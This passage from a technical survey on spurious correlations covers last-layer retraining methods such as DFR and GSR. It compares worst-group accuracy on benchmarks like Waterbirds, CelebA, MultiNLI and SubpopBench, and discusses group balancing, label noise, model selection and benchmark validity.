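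The experiments on real features used a probe trained on data with balanced classes but not balanced groups. Whitening the features gave worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 13.5 points higher than leaving them unchanged, and 23.6 points higher than rescaling each feature separately, the usual first step of DFR. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the negation cue may not lie in a high-variance direction. Adding whitening to DFR itself improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

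The features were the same in each of these comparisons. A probe score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the features contain than to a measurement of it. Comparisons between networks are fair only if the fitting procedure suits all of them equally well. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when the probe's data retain the spurious correlation.

### Features from large pretrained models

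Many practitioners now start from a large general-purpose model and never train its features on their own task. CLIP, for example, turns images and texts into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, so that a photograph and its caption are close together. It can classify an image without task-specific training by comparing the image's embedding with that of a text such as "photo of a waterbird". This is called *zero-shot* classification.

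In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested 11 such models on nine datasets and found zero-shot gaps of up to 80.7 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy. They then asked whether the embeddings lacked the necessary information. The table gives worst-group accuracies for two versions of CLIP with frozen embeddings, one built on a ResNet-50 and the other on ViT-L/14, a larger transformer.

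| Classifier on CLIP embeddings | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 25.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| Linear probe, unbalanced data | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| DFR with inferred groups (better of two versions) | 63.9% | 65.9% | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |

The ordinary linear probe had an average accuracy of at least 93% in all four cases, so the usual way of evaluating embeddings would not have revealed the problem. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was much lower than that of the untrained zero-shot classifier. The probe did far better where the training data were balanced. On Living17, where the groups within each class are nearly equal in size, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 84.0% for the linear probe, compared with 4.0% for zero-shot classification.

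The DFR figures understate what balanced retraining could achieve, because Zhang and Ré assumed that the training data had no group labels. They used CLIP's correct and incorrect classifications as stand-ins for the groups. Their own *contrastive adapter* is a small two-layer network that transforms the frozen embeddings, learning to pull together images of the same class that CLIP had placed far apart and to push apart similar images of different classes. Its success shows that the embeddings contained most of the information needed to recognize the worst groups. But the adapter is nonlinear, so its success does not show that a linear layer could have extracted as much.

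More recent models have not made the problem disappear. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how much models from five families depend on the objects that usually appear together, such as a toaster and a microwave. The families include self-supervised models such as DINOv3, successors of CLIP and multimodal language models. To decide which pairs are typical, they counted how often two categories $i$ and $j$ share an image in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and computed

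$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share that contain both. The value is zero if the two appear together as often as chance would predict, and one if they always appear together. If each is in 1% of the images and both are in 0.5%, it is 0.74.

Models in every family were 5.4 to 11.0 points worse at recognizing the same kinds of object when they appeared with atypical objects. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. Real photographs of unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes to test combinations that never occur in COCO.

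These gaps are much smaller than those of the CLIP models on Waterbirds, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. We also cannot tell from them whether the fault lies in the features or in the layers that use them. Finding out would require a probe fitted on data with balanced combinations of objects. Gairola and colleagues changed the combinations in the training data by pasting objects into scenes where they rarely occur. This narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on the artificial scenes, but by no more than 1.6 points on real photographs.

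## Controlled experiments: how the retraining data decide the result

A probe is fitted on balanced data, but many practitioners have only data with the same imbalance as the training set. LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining on such data seemed to help too. They used the 95/5 split of the training set described earlier and, in both stages, balanced the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, with no extra data or labels. They called this a "free lunch" and left the cause open, because minority examples were equally rare in both parts of the split. The split lowered accuracy only on MultiNLI, probably because the network there still needed more training data.

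### Two explanations that failed

Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class mean late in training. Majority groups dominate those means, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features might classify minority groups poorly. Features of unseen images do not collapse, so a new last layer fitted to them by gradient descent might approach a better maximum-margin classifier. Such a classifier has the best possible worst-group accuracy under some conditions but, as shown in the theory above, very poor worst-group accuracy under others.

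They measured collapse by comparing the spread of the features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread of the class means, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Under collapse the measure goes to zero. The two matrices would take 150 GiB for a ResNet-50, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace from a few random vectors, which takes about 2 MiB. After an early drop the measure stayed roughly level, even beyond three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Collapse may still happen later, but later collapse could not explain a gain that appears after normal training.

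The experiments did not support the second half of the hypothesis either. The retrained layer had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and zero on CivilComments.

### Varying the balance of both stages

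Hill and colleagues then removed examples within each class until the ratio of minority to majority examples was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, keeping the classes equal in size and the total constant. They did this separately for the training set and the held-out set. At a ratio of 1.0, the retraining amounts to DFR. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave the held-out data to the model with standard training.

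Retraining clearly beat standard training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse than standard training when the held-out set was less balanced. Retraining only the last layer at a given ratio scored about as well as training the whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The same pattern held for Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, on the two image datasets.

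The worst-group accuracies of the two procedures had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. On CelebA the correlation dropped to 0.35 at one of the five held-out ratios, so the explanation is less certain there. Hill and colleagues also set the ratios themselves and held the amount of data fixed, which is better evidence than the correlations, since those show only that the two accuracies rise together.

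The two-feature model from the theory section predicts the result. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of the held-out examples, as it did in training, a new last layer fitted on plenty of data learns the old rule again, $2c + 2.94s$. The rule changes only if that percentage changes. Hill and colleagues leave open how retraining shifts weight between core and spurious features in a real network.

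### Class balancing as hidden group balancing

Part of the "free lunch" came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by upsampling, which can do serious damage during long training of a whole network, and retraining repaired some of that damage. When Hill and colleagues used no balancing in either stage, retraining on equally imbalanced data did not clearly beat standard training on any of the four benchmarks.

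The rest came from the held-out data, because balancing the classes also changes the groups' shares. The table lists the worst-group accuracies LaBonte and colleagues obtained by last-layer retraining alongside the smallest group's share of the retraining data, calculated from the validation counts.

| Dataset | Smallest share, no balancing | Smallest share, classes balanced | Accuracy, no balancing | Accuracy, classes balanced | Accuracy, groups balanced |
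|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 19% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups, and it works about as well as DFR. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so class balancing changes neither the group shares nor the accuracy. CelebA fits this pattern less well, since accuracy rose by 32 points even though blond men still made up only 3% of the sample. Much of that rise may have come from removing the general bias towards predicting "not blond", which had lowered accuracy for blond people of either gender.

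Another reason retraining looks better than it should on Waterbirds is that the validation set is better balanced than the training set. Retraining on that validation set without balancing reached 88.0%, compared with 81.9% for class-balanced training of the whole network. On the other three datasets, unbalanced retraining scored below class-balanced training. The measured gain from a correction fitted on the Waterbirds validation set therefore includes the effect of better data as well as that of a better method. Hill and colleagues used a fifth of the training set instead.

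This does not account for the gain that LaBonte and colleagues also reported on Waterbirds when they split only the training set. But 5% of that set is 240 images, about three of which show waterbirds on land, so it is hard to tell a real effect from chance.

The same explanation applies to AFR, whose weights also favour the minority groups. Hill and colleagues found that retraining can make up for a poor choice of balancing method during the original training. On CelebA, a network trained with class upweighting did very badly, but class-balanced retraining brought it to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network.

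Hill and colleagues infer from these results that DFR is probably the upper limit for last-layer retraining without group labels. An earlier result on MultiNLI seems to conflict with that. LaBonte and colleagues selected the held-out examples on which an early copy of the network had the highest loss, and reached 73.3%, compared with 70.8% for their version of DFR. They used group labels only for tuning. The difference is small, and another implementation of DFR reached 72.6%, but it raises the question of whether equal shares are the best target.

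### Whether equal shares are the best target

MultiNLI also caused problems in the ratio experiment, where accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to a need for over-represented majority groups, citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The experiments in that paper directly show a more general result, that the best models used unequal total weights for the groups on every benchmark.

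Their method, GSR, trains the network on 90% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 10%, for which it needs no group labels. A separate *target set* with group labels serves to judge the outcome. After each fit, GSR calculates how the target loss $R$ would change if retraining example $i$ received slightly more weight $w_i$:

$$\frac{dR}{dw_i} = -\,\nabla R^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

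The gradients $\nabla R$ and $\nabla \ell_i$ are taken with respect to the last layer's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retraining loss. If reducing the loss on example $i$ would also reduce the target loss, the derivative is negative and GSR raises $w_i$. GSR prioritizes the target groups with the highest loss, then refits and repeats. Leaving out $H$, which accounts for the curvature of the loss, lowered the average worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks from 82.5% to 79.4%.

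GSR beat DFR on MultiNLI (78.5% against 74.7%) and on the version of CivilComments with overlapping identities (71.7% against 70.1%). The two tied on Waterbirds, and GSR was slightly behind on CelebA. The MultiNLI gain can't be attributed to unequal group shares alone, because GSR also varies the weights within each group and retrains on about 20,600 examples, whereas a balanced draw from the MultiNLI validation set has at most 3,678.

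Holstege and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the group weights. Starting from the standard weights, they alternately refit the last layer and adjusted each group's weight to lower the loss on separate validation data. They applied this to five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In 12 of the 15 cases, the measure they were optimizing improved significantly at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce one or two such results. Only five improvements exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points.

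Their bias–variance formula predicts that equal weights overshoot most when data are scarce, and the results match. Optimized weights helped most on Waterbirds, where they had also drawn the validation data from the training distribution. When they shrank CelebA, the benefit peaked at around a tenth of the original data. It fell again at a twentieth, probably because too few validation examples remained to tune the weights.

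Pan and colleagues asked whether equal shares are the only good choice even with unlimited data. They modelled the features as normally distributed and calculated the adjusted accuracy of the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 mixtures of four groups. Equal shares gave 92.1%, which no mixture can beat in this calculation because adjusted accuracy is accuracy on an equal mixture. Thousands of other mixtures came very close, with every mixture in the top tenth giving at least 91.8%.

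The two-feature model suggests why. The group shares affect its log-odds only through how common the two labels are at each value of $s$. If 90% of the examples have $s = +1$ and 10% have $s = -1$, with the labels evenly split in both, the best rule is still $2c$, so with enough data this heavy imbalance does not reduce accuracy. Adjusted accuracy also changes little near equal shares. If $s$ agrees with the label in 60% of the examples instead of 50%, the mean of the group accuracies drops only from 84.1% to 83.6%.

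Worst-group accuracy drops more in the same example, from 84.1% to 78.7%, so nearly equal adjusted accuracies can hide a real loss for the worst group. Pan and colleagues derive their recommendations from adjusted accuracy and check worst-group accuracy by experiment. Their method estimates how separable the label and the attribute are in the features, then moves the group shares in the direction that should raise adjusted accuracy fastest, which is often not towards equal shares.

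When they retrained with these shares on the same number of examples, DFR and SELF kept their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and AFR and GSR kept or improved theirs. This matters most to someone who has to pay for every additional minority example. They also resampled an artificial version of Waterbirds and trained the whole network on it. The new shares raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 54.1% with oversampling, but only from 83.7% to 84.8% with undersampling. The mean group accuracy they report for ordinary undersampling, 77.7%, cannot be right, because it is lower than the worst-group accuracy of 83.7%.

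### When the shares hardly matter

For some attributes, balancing makes almost no difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) defined groups by an attribute alone, such as a patient's age or the angle of an X-ray. They refitted the last layer on eleven equal-sized datasets in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether or not the retraining data included any. On skin images, however, accuracy on images from one source was almost ten points lower when the retraining data included none from that source.

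Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would be sensitive: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model initially did on it, and how uneven its classes were. Alloula and colleagues propose that sensitivity depends on how much the groups' feature distributions differ among examples with the same label. They measure this by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

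If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for both labels, their theorem limits how much two last layers fitted on different group shares can differ in accuracy on a group $a$:

$$|\text{Acc}'(a) - \text{Acc}''(a)| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

When the groups have the same mix of labels, each last layer's accuracy on a group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy, so changing the layer can add at most $2\varepsilon$ to the overall difference.

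The bound is loose. In an experiment on classifying coloured digits as even or odd, the distance between digits below and above five was 0.17, which permits a difference of 34 points. The argument rests mainly on the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply on a range of digits missing from the retraining data but hardly changed on a missing colour, and the distance between colours was about half that between digit ranges. In two large radiology models, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing those models' data by imaging procedure or view raised mean subgroup accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

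Alloula and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty that reduced the separation by about 13%, and the model's already slight sensitivity disappeared. This is some evidence of a causal link, though the effect was tiny.

These results do not show that balancing is unnecessary on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues could predict the background from the features with about 91% accuracy in the worst group, which implies a distance of at least 0.82, too large for the theorem to rule anything out. Alloula and colleagues also studied changes in how common an attribute is, whereas the harm in Waterbirds comes from the attribute's association with the label.

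### Wrong group labels

Any method that balances groups by their recorded labels depends on those labels being right, and small error rates do more harm than one might expect. Let $\pi$ be the true minority share and $p$ the probability that an annotator records the wrong attribute. The fraction of genuine minority examples among those recorded as minority is

$$\frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p) + (1-\pi)p}$$

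When the minority makes up $\pi = 5\%$ of the data and $p = 5\%$ of group labels are wrong, only half of the examples labelled as minority belong to it, because the much larger majority contributes as many mislabelled examples as there are correctly labelled minority ones. A sample balanced using these labels therefore contains only about 25% minority examples. In the two-feature model, this lowers worst-group accuracy after retraining from 84.1% to 67.5%. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy falls to 57.3%, and with random labels it falls to 31.8%, the same as standard training.

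Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied how errors in group labels affect last-layer retraining in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation of Domains*. In both theory and experiments, the performance of downsampling and upweighting falls toward that of standard training as the noise grows. Their method infers the groups instead of using annotations, and on several datasets it did better than annotation-based methods once 5% of the labels were wrong.

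GSR is less exposed to labelling errors in the groups because it does not use group labels for the retraining examples. It gave one of the highest weights to an image of a waterbird whose background mixes land and water, although the dataset's label does not mark the image as ambiguous. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the *class* labels in the retraining data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave almost no weight to mislabelled minority examples. They kept the target set clean throughout, so it makes sense to spend a limited annotation budget on the target set first.

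### Few minority examples and unstable training

A retraining set with only a few minority examples can give most of the improvement that a balanced one does. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced retraining set and gradually replaced its worst-group examples with others of the same class, keeping the total constant. On CelebA they began with 92 images per group, so keeping a quarter of the blond men left 23 of them and 161 blond women. On average across the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the total improvement over standard training.

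When retraining uses too few worst-group examples, the result depends on chance. On Waterbirds, shares under 20% left fewer than ten worst-group images, and the models behaved inconsistently. On CelebA, the version of SELF that picks its examples at random averaged 80.2%, but with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, compared with 0.9 for the version that picks them by disagreement between models. The minimax bound described earlier explains why more majority examples may not help.

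Repeating the scarce examples (upsampling) or raising their weight (upweighting) can stop helping if training runs too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained whole networks to completion with three ways of balancing the classes. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting did well at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. They believe the networks overfit the minority group within the rarer class, whose examples recur often during training. Stopping training early, at the right time, appeared to prevent the collapse, which is consistent with the theory that loss weights lose their effect as training continues.

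Discarding data avoids the repetition but can remove examples from groups that are already small. Balancing the Waterbirds classes this way cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, it keeps all 1,387 blond men and discards only people who are not blond, a class with nearly equal numbers of men and women. So discarding data hurt on Waterbirds and helped on CelebA.

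LaBonte and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture in the 2024 study, discarding part of the larger class to reach a ratio of two or three to one and then upsampling the remaining data. The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the ratio did not require group labels, because using worst-*class* accuracy led to the same choices.

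Hill and colleagues saw the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they balanced groups instead of classes, whether by upsampling or upweighting. Upweighting groups also failed on MultiNLI. Refitting only the last layer is safer because the features cannot change to fit a few repeated images, but the balancing method still mattered. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues found that DFR did consistently better when they discarded data than when they upsampled or upweighted. They retrained without any penalty on the size of the weights, which may partly explain this result, since Welfert and colleagues used a strong penalty on the same dataset and found only a small difference between discarding and upweighting.

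## Comparisons of many methods on many datasets

Last-layer retraining drew wide attention in 2022 because it did about as well as methods that retrain the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with standard training and several robust methods on the four standard benchmarks, using the version of CivilComments with eight separate identities. Each pair of figures below gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy, in percent.

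| | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Spread Spurious Attribute | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels used | None | Validation, for tuning | Validation, for training and tuning | Training and validation | Validation, for training and tuning |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 89.0 / 92.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 89.8 / 92.8 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
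| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 76.6 / 79.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the validation set's group labels to infer those of the training set. It uses the same labels as DFR, and each method did better on two benchmarks. Group DRO beat DFR by three points on MultiNLI and was within 1.5 points of it on the other benchmarks. But on CelebA, Group DRO needed group labels for all 162,770 training images and the 19,867 validation images, whereas DFR needed them only for the validation images.

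Group DRO and Just Train Twice use the validation images only to choose settings, while DFR also trains on them. This favours DFR on Waterbirds, where the validation set is much better balanced than the training set.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points but lowered mean accuracy by four or five points, except on MultiNLI, where the mean fell by less than one point. These means weight each group by its share of the training data, so they describe performance when the groups appear in the same proportions as in training. With other weights, DFR can raise the mean. In later Waterbirds experiments by Yang and colleagues, DFR raised unweighted accuracy on the test set from 84.1% to 92.3%, because half of the test birds of each kind appear on their unusual background.

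Papers on new methods still use the 2022 scores for comparison. *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. It also adds a score of 72.8% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the indoor or outdoor background is the spurious cue. Yang and colleagues measured 81.4% for DFR on MetaShift, and 82.1% for standard training. The gap of nearly nine points between the two DFR scores is larger than most differences between methods, and probably reflects different versions of the data or different training. Rankings are more trustworthy when one team runs every method under the same protocol.

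### Twelve datasets under one protocol

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets from vision, language and medicine in a benchmark called SubpopBench. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, kept the one that did best on the validation set, and repeated it with three random seeds. In total, they trained over 10,000 models.

Their main results assume that the attribute is unrecorded in both the training and validation data. Methods that normally balance groups must therefore balance classes instead, so "DFR" in these results means class-balanced last-layer retraining on the validation set. The table also includes classifier re-training (CRT), an older method for rare classes, which refits the last layer with balanced classes on the training data. All figures are worst-group accuracies. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no recorded attributes, so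 their worst group is the worst class.

| Dataset | Task | Standard training | DFR | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 69.1% | 89.0% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 57.6% | 73.7% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | 66.4% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | 82.1% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| ImageNetBG | Objects on exchanged backgrounds | 76.8% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
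| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object in six contexts | 35.0% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| Living17 | Animals of unseen subtypes | 27.7% | 26.3% | 31.1% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Disease on chest X-rays | 68.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| CheXpert | Disease on chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia, X-rays from two hospitals | 50.1% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| MIMICNotes | Death in hospital, from clinical notes | 80.4% | 80.2% | 83.4% |
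| Average | | 59.9% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

DFR had the highest average of all the algorithms, but its advantage over standard training came entirely from CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets, it was on average 0.6 points worse than standard training.

The largest gain, 34 points on CheXpert, comes mostly from correcting class imbalance and has little to do with spurious features. The groups combine race and gender, which have almost no statistical association with the label, but about 90% of the images belong to one class. Standard training favours that class, and almost any method that favours the rarer one removes the bias. Seven other algorithms that do this scored between 73.7% and 75.1%. On MIMIC-CXR, where the task is the same but the classes are split roughly 60 to 40, DFR produced no gain.

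DFR's lead over CRT depends on Waterbirds. Without that dataset, CRT averages 65.1% and DFR 64.2%. Both methods retrain the last layer with balanced classes, so much of the 13-point difference on Waterbirds plausibly comes from DFR's use of validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. DFR has a similar advantage on NICO++, because Yang and colleagues removed rare combinations of object and context from the training set but kept them in the validation set. DFR can therefore learn from combinations that the other methods never train on.

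Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage in SubpopBench. Even with group labels, it reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% in the 2022 comparison. The hyperparameter search varied its learning rate, batch size and the speed at which it changes the group weights, but not the penalty on large network weights, which Sagawa and colleagues had found essential to the method. For DFR, the search did vary the strength of the penalty.

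### Balancing the features or the classifier

To find out where the gains arise, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the classifier separately. They trained each on the original data, on balanced samples, or with weights that compensated for the imbalance. For each type of shift, they averaged the results over the datasets where it dominates. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points.

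| Main type of shift | Features trained on balanced data | Classifier trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As in the probing experiments, the rows for spurious correlation and class imbalance show that balancing the classifier helps a good deal, while balancing the features adds nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude from the other two rows that ordinary features are good enough only for certain shifts.

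The table gives only limited support to that conclusion, though it is plausible. The gain of 1.1 points from better balanced features is small, and the 0.0 for the classifier is probably partly due to the missing attribute labels, since balancing the classes cannot correct an imbalance in the attribute. On MultiNLI, one of the datasets with attribute imbalance, retraining without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points in SubpopBench, while retraining with them raised it by 8.8 points in the 2022 comparison. The features were good enough for a sizeable correction, but the class labels did not provide the information needed to make it.

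Neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes, since there were no examples of the new groups to balance. A further experiment suggests that better features do exist, even though balanced training did not find them. Yang and colleagues started a vision transformer from weights trained on three collections of labelled images: ImageNet-1K with 1.2 million images, ImageNet-21K with 14 million, and SWAG with 3.6 billion Instagram photographs labelled by their hashtags.

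| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, standard | NICO++, DFR | CheXpert, standard | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 81.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 88.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 71.3% |

On NICO++, where retraining gave no benefit with any of these weights, a larger pretraining set raised the accuracy of both methods. On Waterbirds, a larger set left much less for retraining to correct. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not help retraining on chest X-rays. The number of images is also not the only factor, since a CLIP model trained on 2.3 billion captioned images reached only 45.2% on Waterbirds with standard training and 78.4% with DFR.

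Balanced training on the same data rarely produces better features than ordinary training, but better pretraining sometimes does.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Most methods for improving robustness have settings to tune, and researchers usually choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Yang and colleagues asked how much accuracy is lost without those labels. They compared 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training against an ideal criterion, worst-group accuracy on the test set.

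The best simple substitute was worst-*class* accuracy, which needs only the ordinary labels and lost an average of 2.4 points over the 12 datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 10.2 points on average, and 30.9 on CheXpert, where a model can score well while doing poorly on the rarer class. Choosing the model with the smallest calibration error lost 17.9 points on average.

Low worst-class accuracy is a warning of low worst-group accuracy because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. The worst group can do no better than the worst class, but it can do much worse. In CelebA, about 94% of blond people are women, so a model that recognizes 90% of blond women and 30% of blond men is 86% accurate on the whole class. The criterion lost 5.0 points on CelebA and 6.9 on CXRMultisite, where the group that breaks the correlation is also a small part of its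 class.

Group labels don't solve the problem if the validation set contains hardly any minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately kept their data scarce and left the spurious correlation in the validation set, as it would be in many medical projects. They found tuning and model selection unreliable under these conditions. If a model's true accuracy on the minority group is 70%, an estimate from ten images has a standard error of 14 points, so the setting that looks best may do so only by chance.

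Delzer and Bender tested DFR, a post-hoc version of Group DRO and three corrections that use explanations of a model's decisions. These three generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which makes minimal changes to images that change the model's answer, then adds the altered images to the training data to break spurious correlations. It was also the only method tested that needed no group labels. When the others had to rely on groups found automatically, complex features and very small minorities made those groups hard to identify.

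### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Yang and colleagues compared many models on the same dataset and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower *precision* on their worst class. Precision is the share of the cases assigned to a class that belong there, and it may matter more than worst-group accuracy to someone who acts on a prediction.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Of 1,000 patients, 100 belong to a rare class. A model correctly identifies 42 of them and wrongly assigns 18 other patients to the class, so its precision is 42 out of 60, or 70%. After rebalancing, it correctly identifies 76 but wrongly assigns 216 of the other 900 to the class. Accuracy on the worst class rises from 42% to 76%, while precision falls from 70% to 26%. The rebalanced model may be preferable if a positive prediction leads to a harmless second test, but probably not if it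 leads to surgery.

Yang and colleagues' own Waterbirds results don't show this trade-off, which they call fundamental. With group labels, DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than standard training (91.0% against 69.1%) and higher worst-class precision (77.5% against 60.7%). A last layer that stops relying on the background makes fewer errors of both kinds. The trade-off arises when a correction mainly makes the model more likely to predict a rare class, as in the example. Yang and colleagues also report a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, which would be a benefit because a smaller error is better.

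### Benchmarks that disagree

Averages over many datasets are most useful when the datasets rank the methods in roughly the same order, but the rankings often differ. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) reanalyzed the SubpopBench results with group labels and found that methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++. DFR, for example, ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

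Some of this disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has up to 360 groups with 50 test images each, and the score depends on the worst group. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, the standard deviation between runs on NICO++ reached 4.1 points, while nearly all methods scored between 25% and 38%. The top method can also differ between studies of the same benchmark. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods on Waterbirds, LISA, which trains on blends of examples, came first with 87.0%.

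Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark can measure robustness to spurious correlations. *ERM failure* requires standard training to do clearly worse on some groups than on others. *Discriminative power* requires that different methods get different scores. *Convergent validity* requires a benchmark to agree more closely with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

The last test needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use

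$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

where $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model with standard training, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with reweighted groups. If reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable, $K$ is large, which suggests that the spurious correlation was a main source of difficulty. Unlike a count of how often attribute and label occur together, $K$ also reflects how easily the network can detect each of them. As one would hope, it rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

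CelebA has the highest $K$, at 2.39. Waterbirds and a copy of it with urban and rural backgrounds both have 1.32. NICO++ has −0.47 and seems to be difficult for other reasons. ImageNetBG failed all three tests, because standard training did almost equally well on all its groups and the methods scored within a few points of one another. MultiNLI failed only the test of convergent validity. This counts less against MultiNLI than it seems to, because its $K$ comes from a language model and most of the others come from an image network, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing $K$ across the two.

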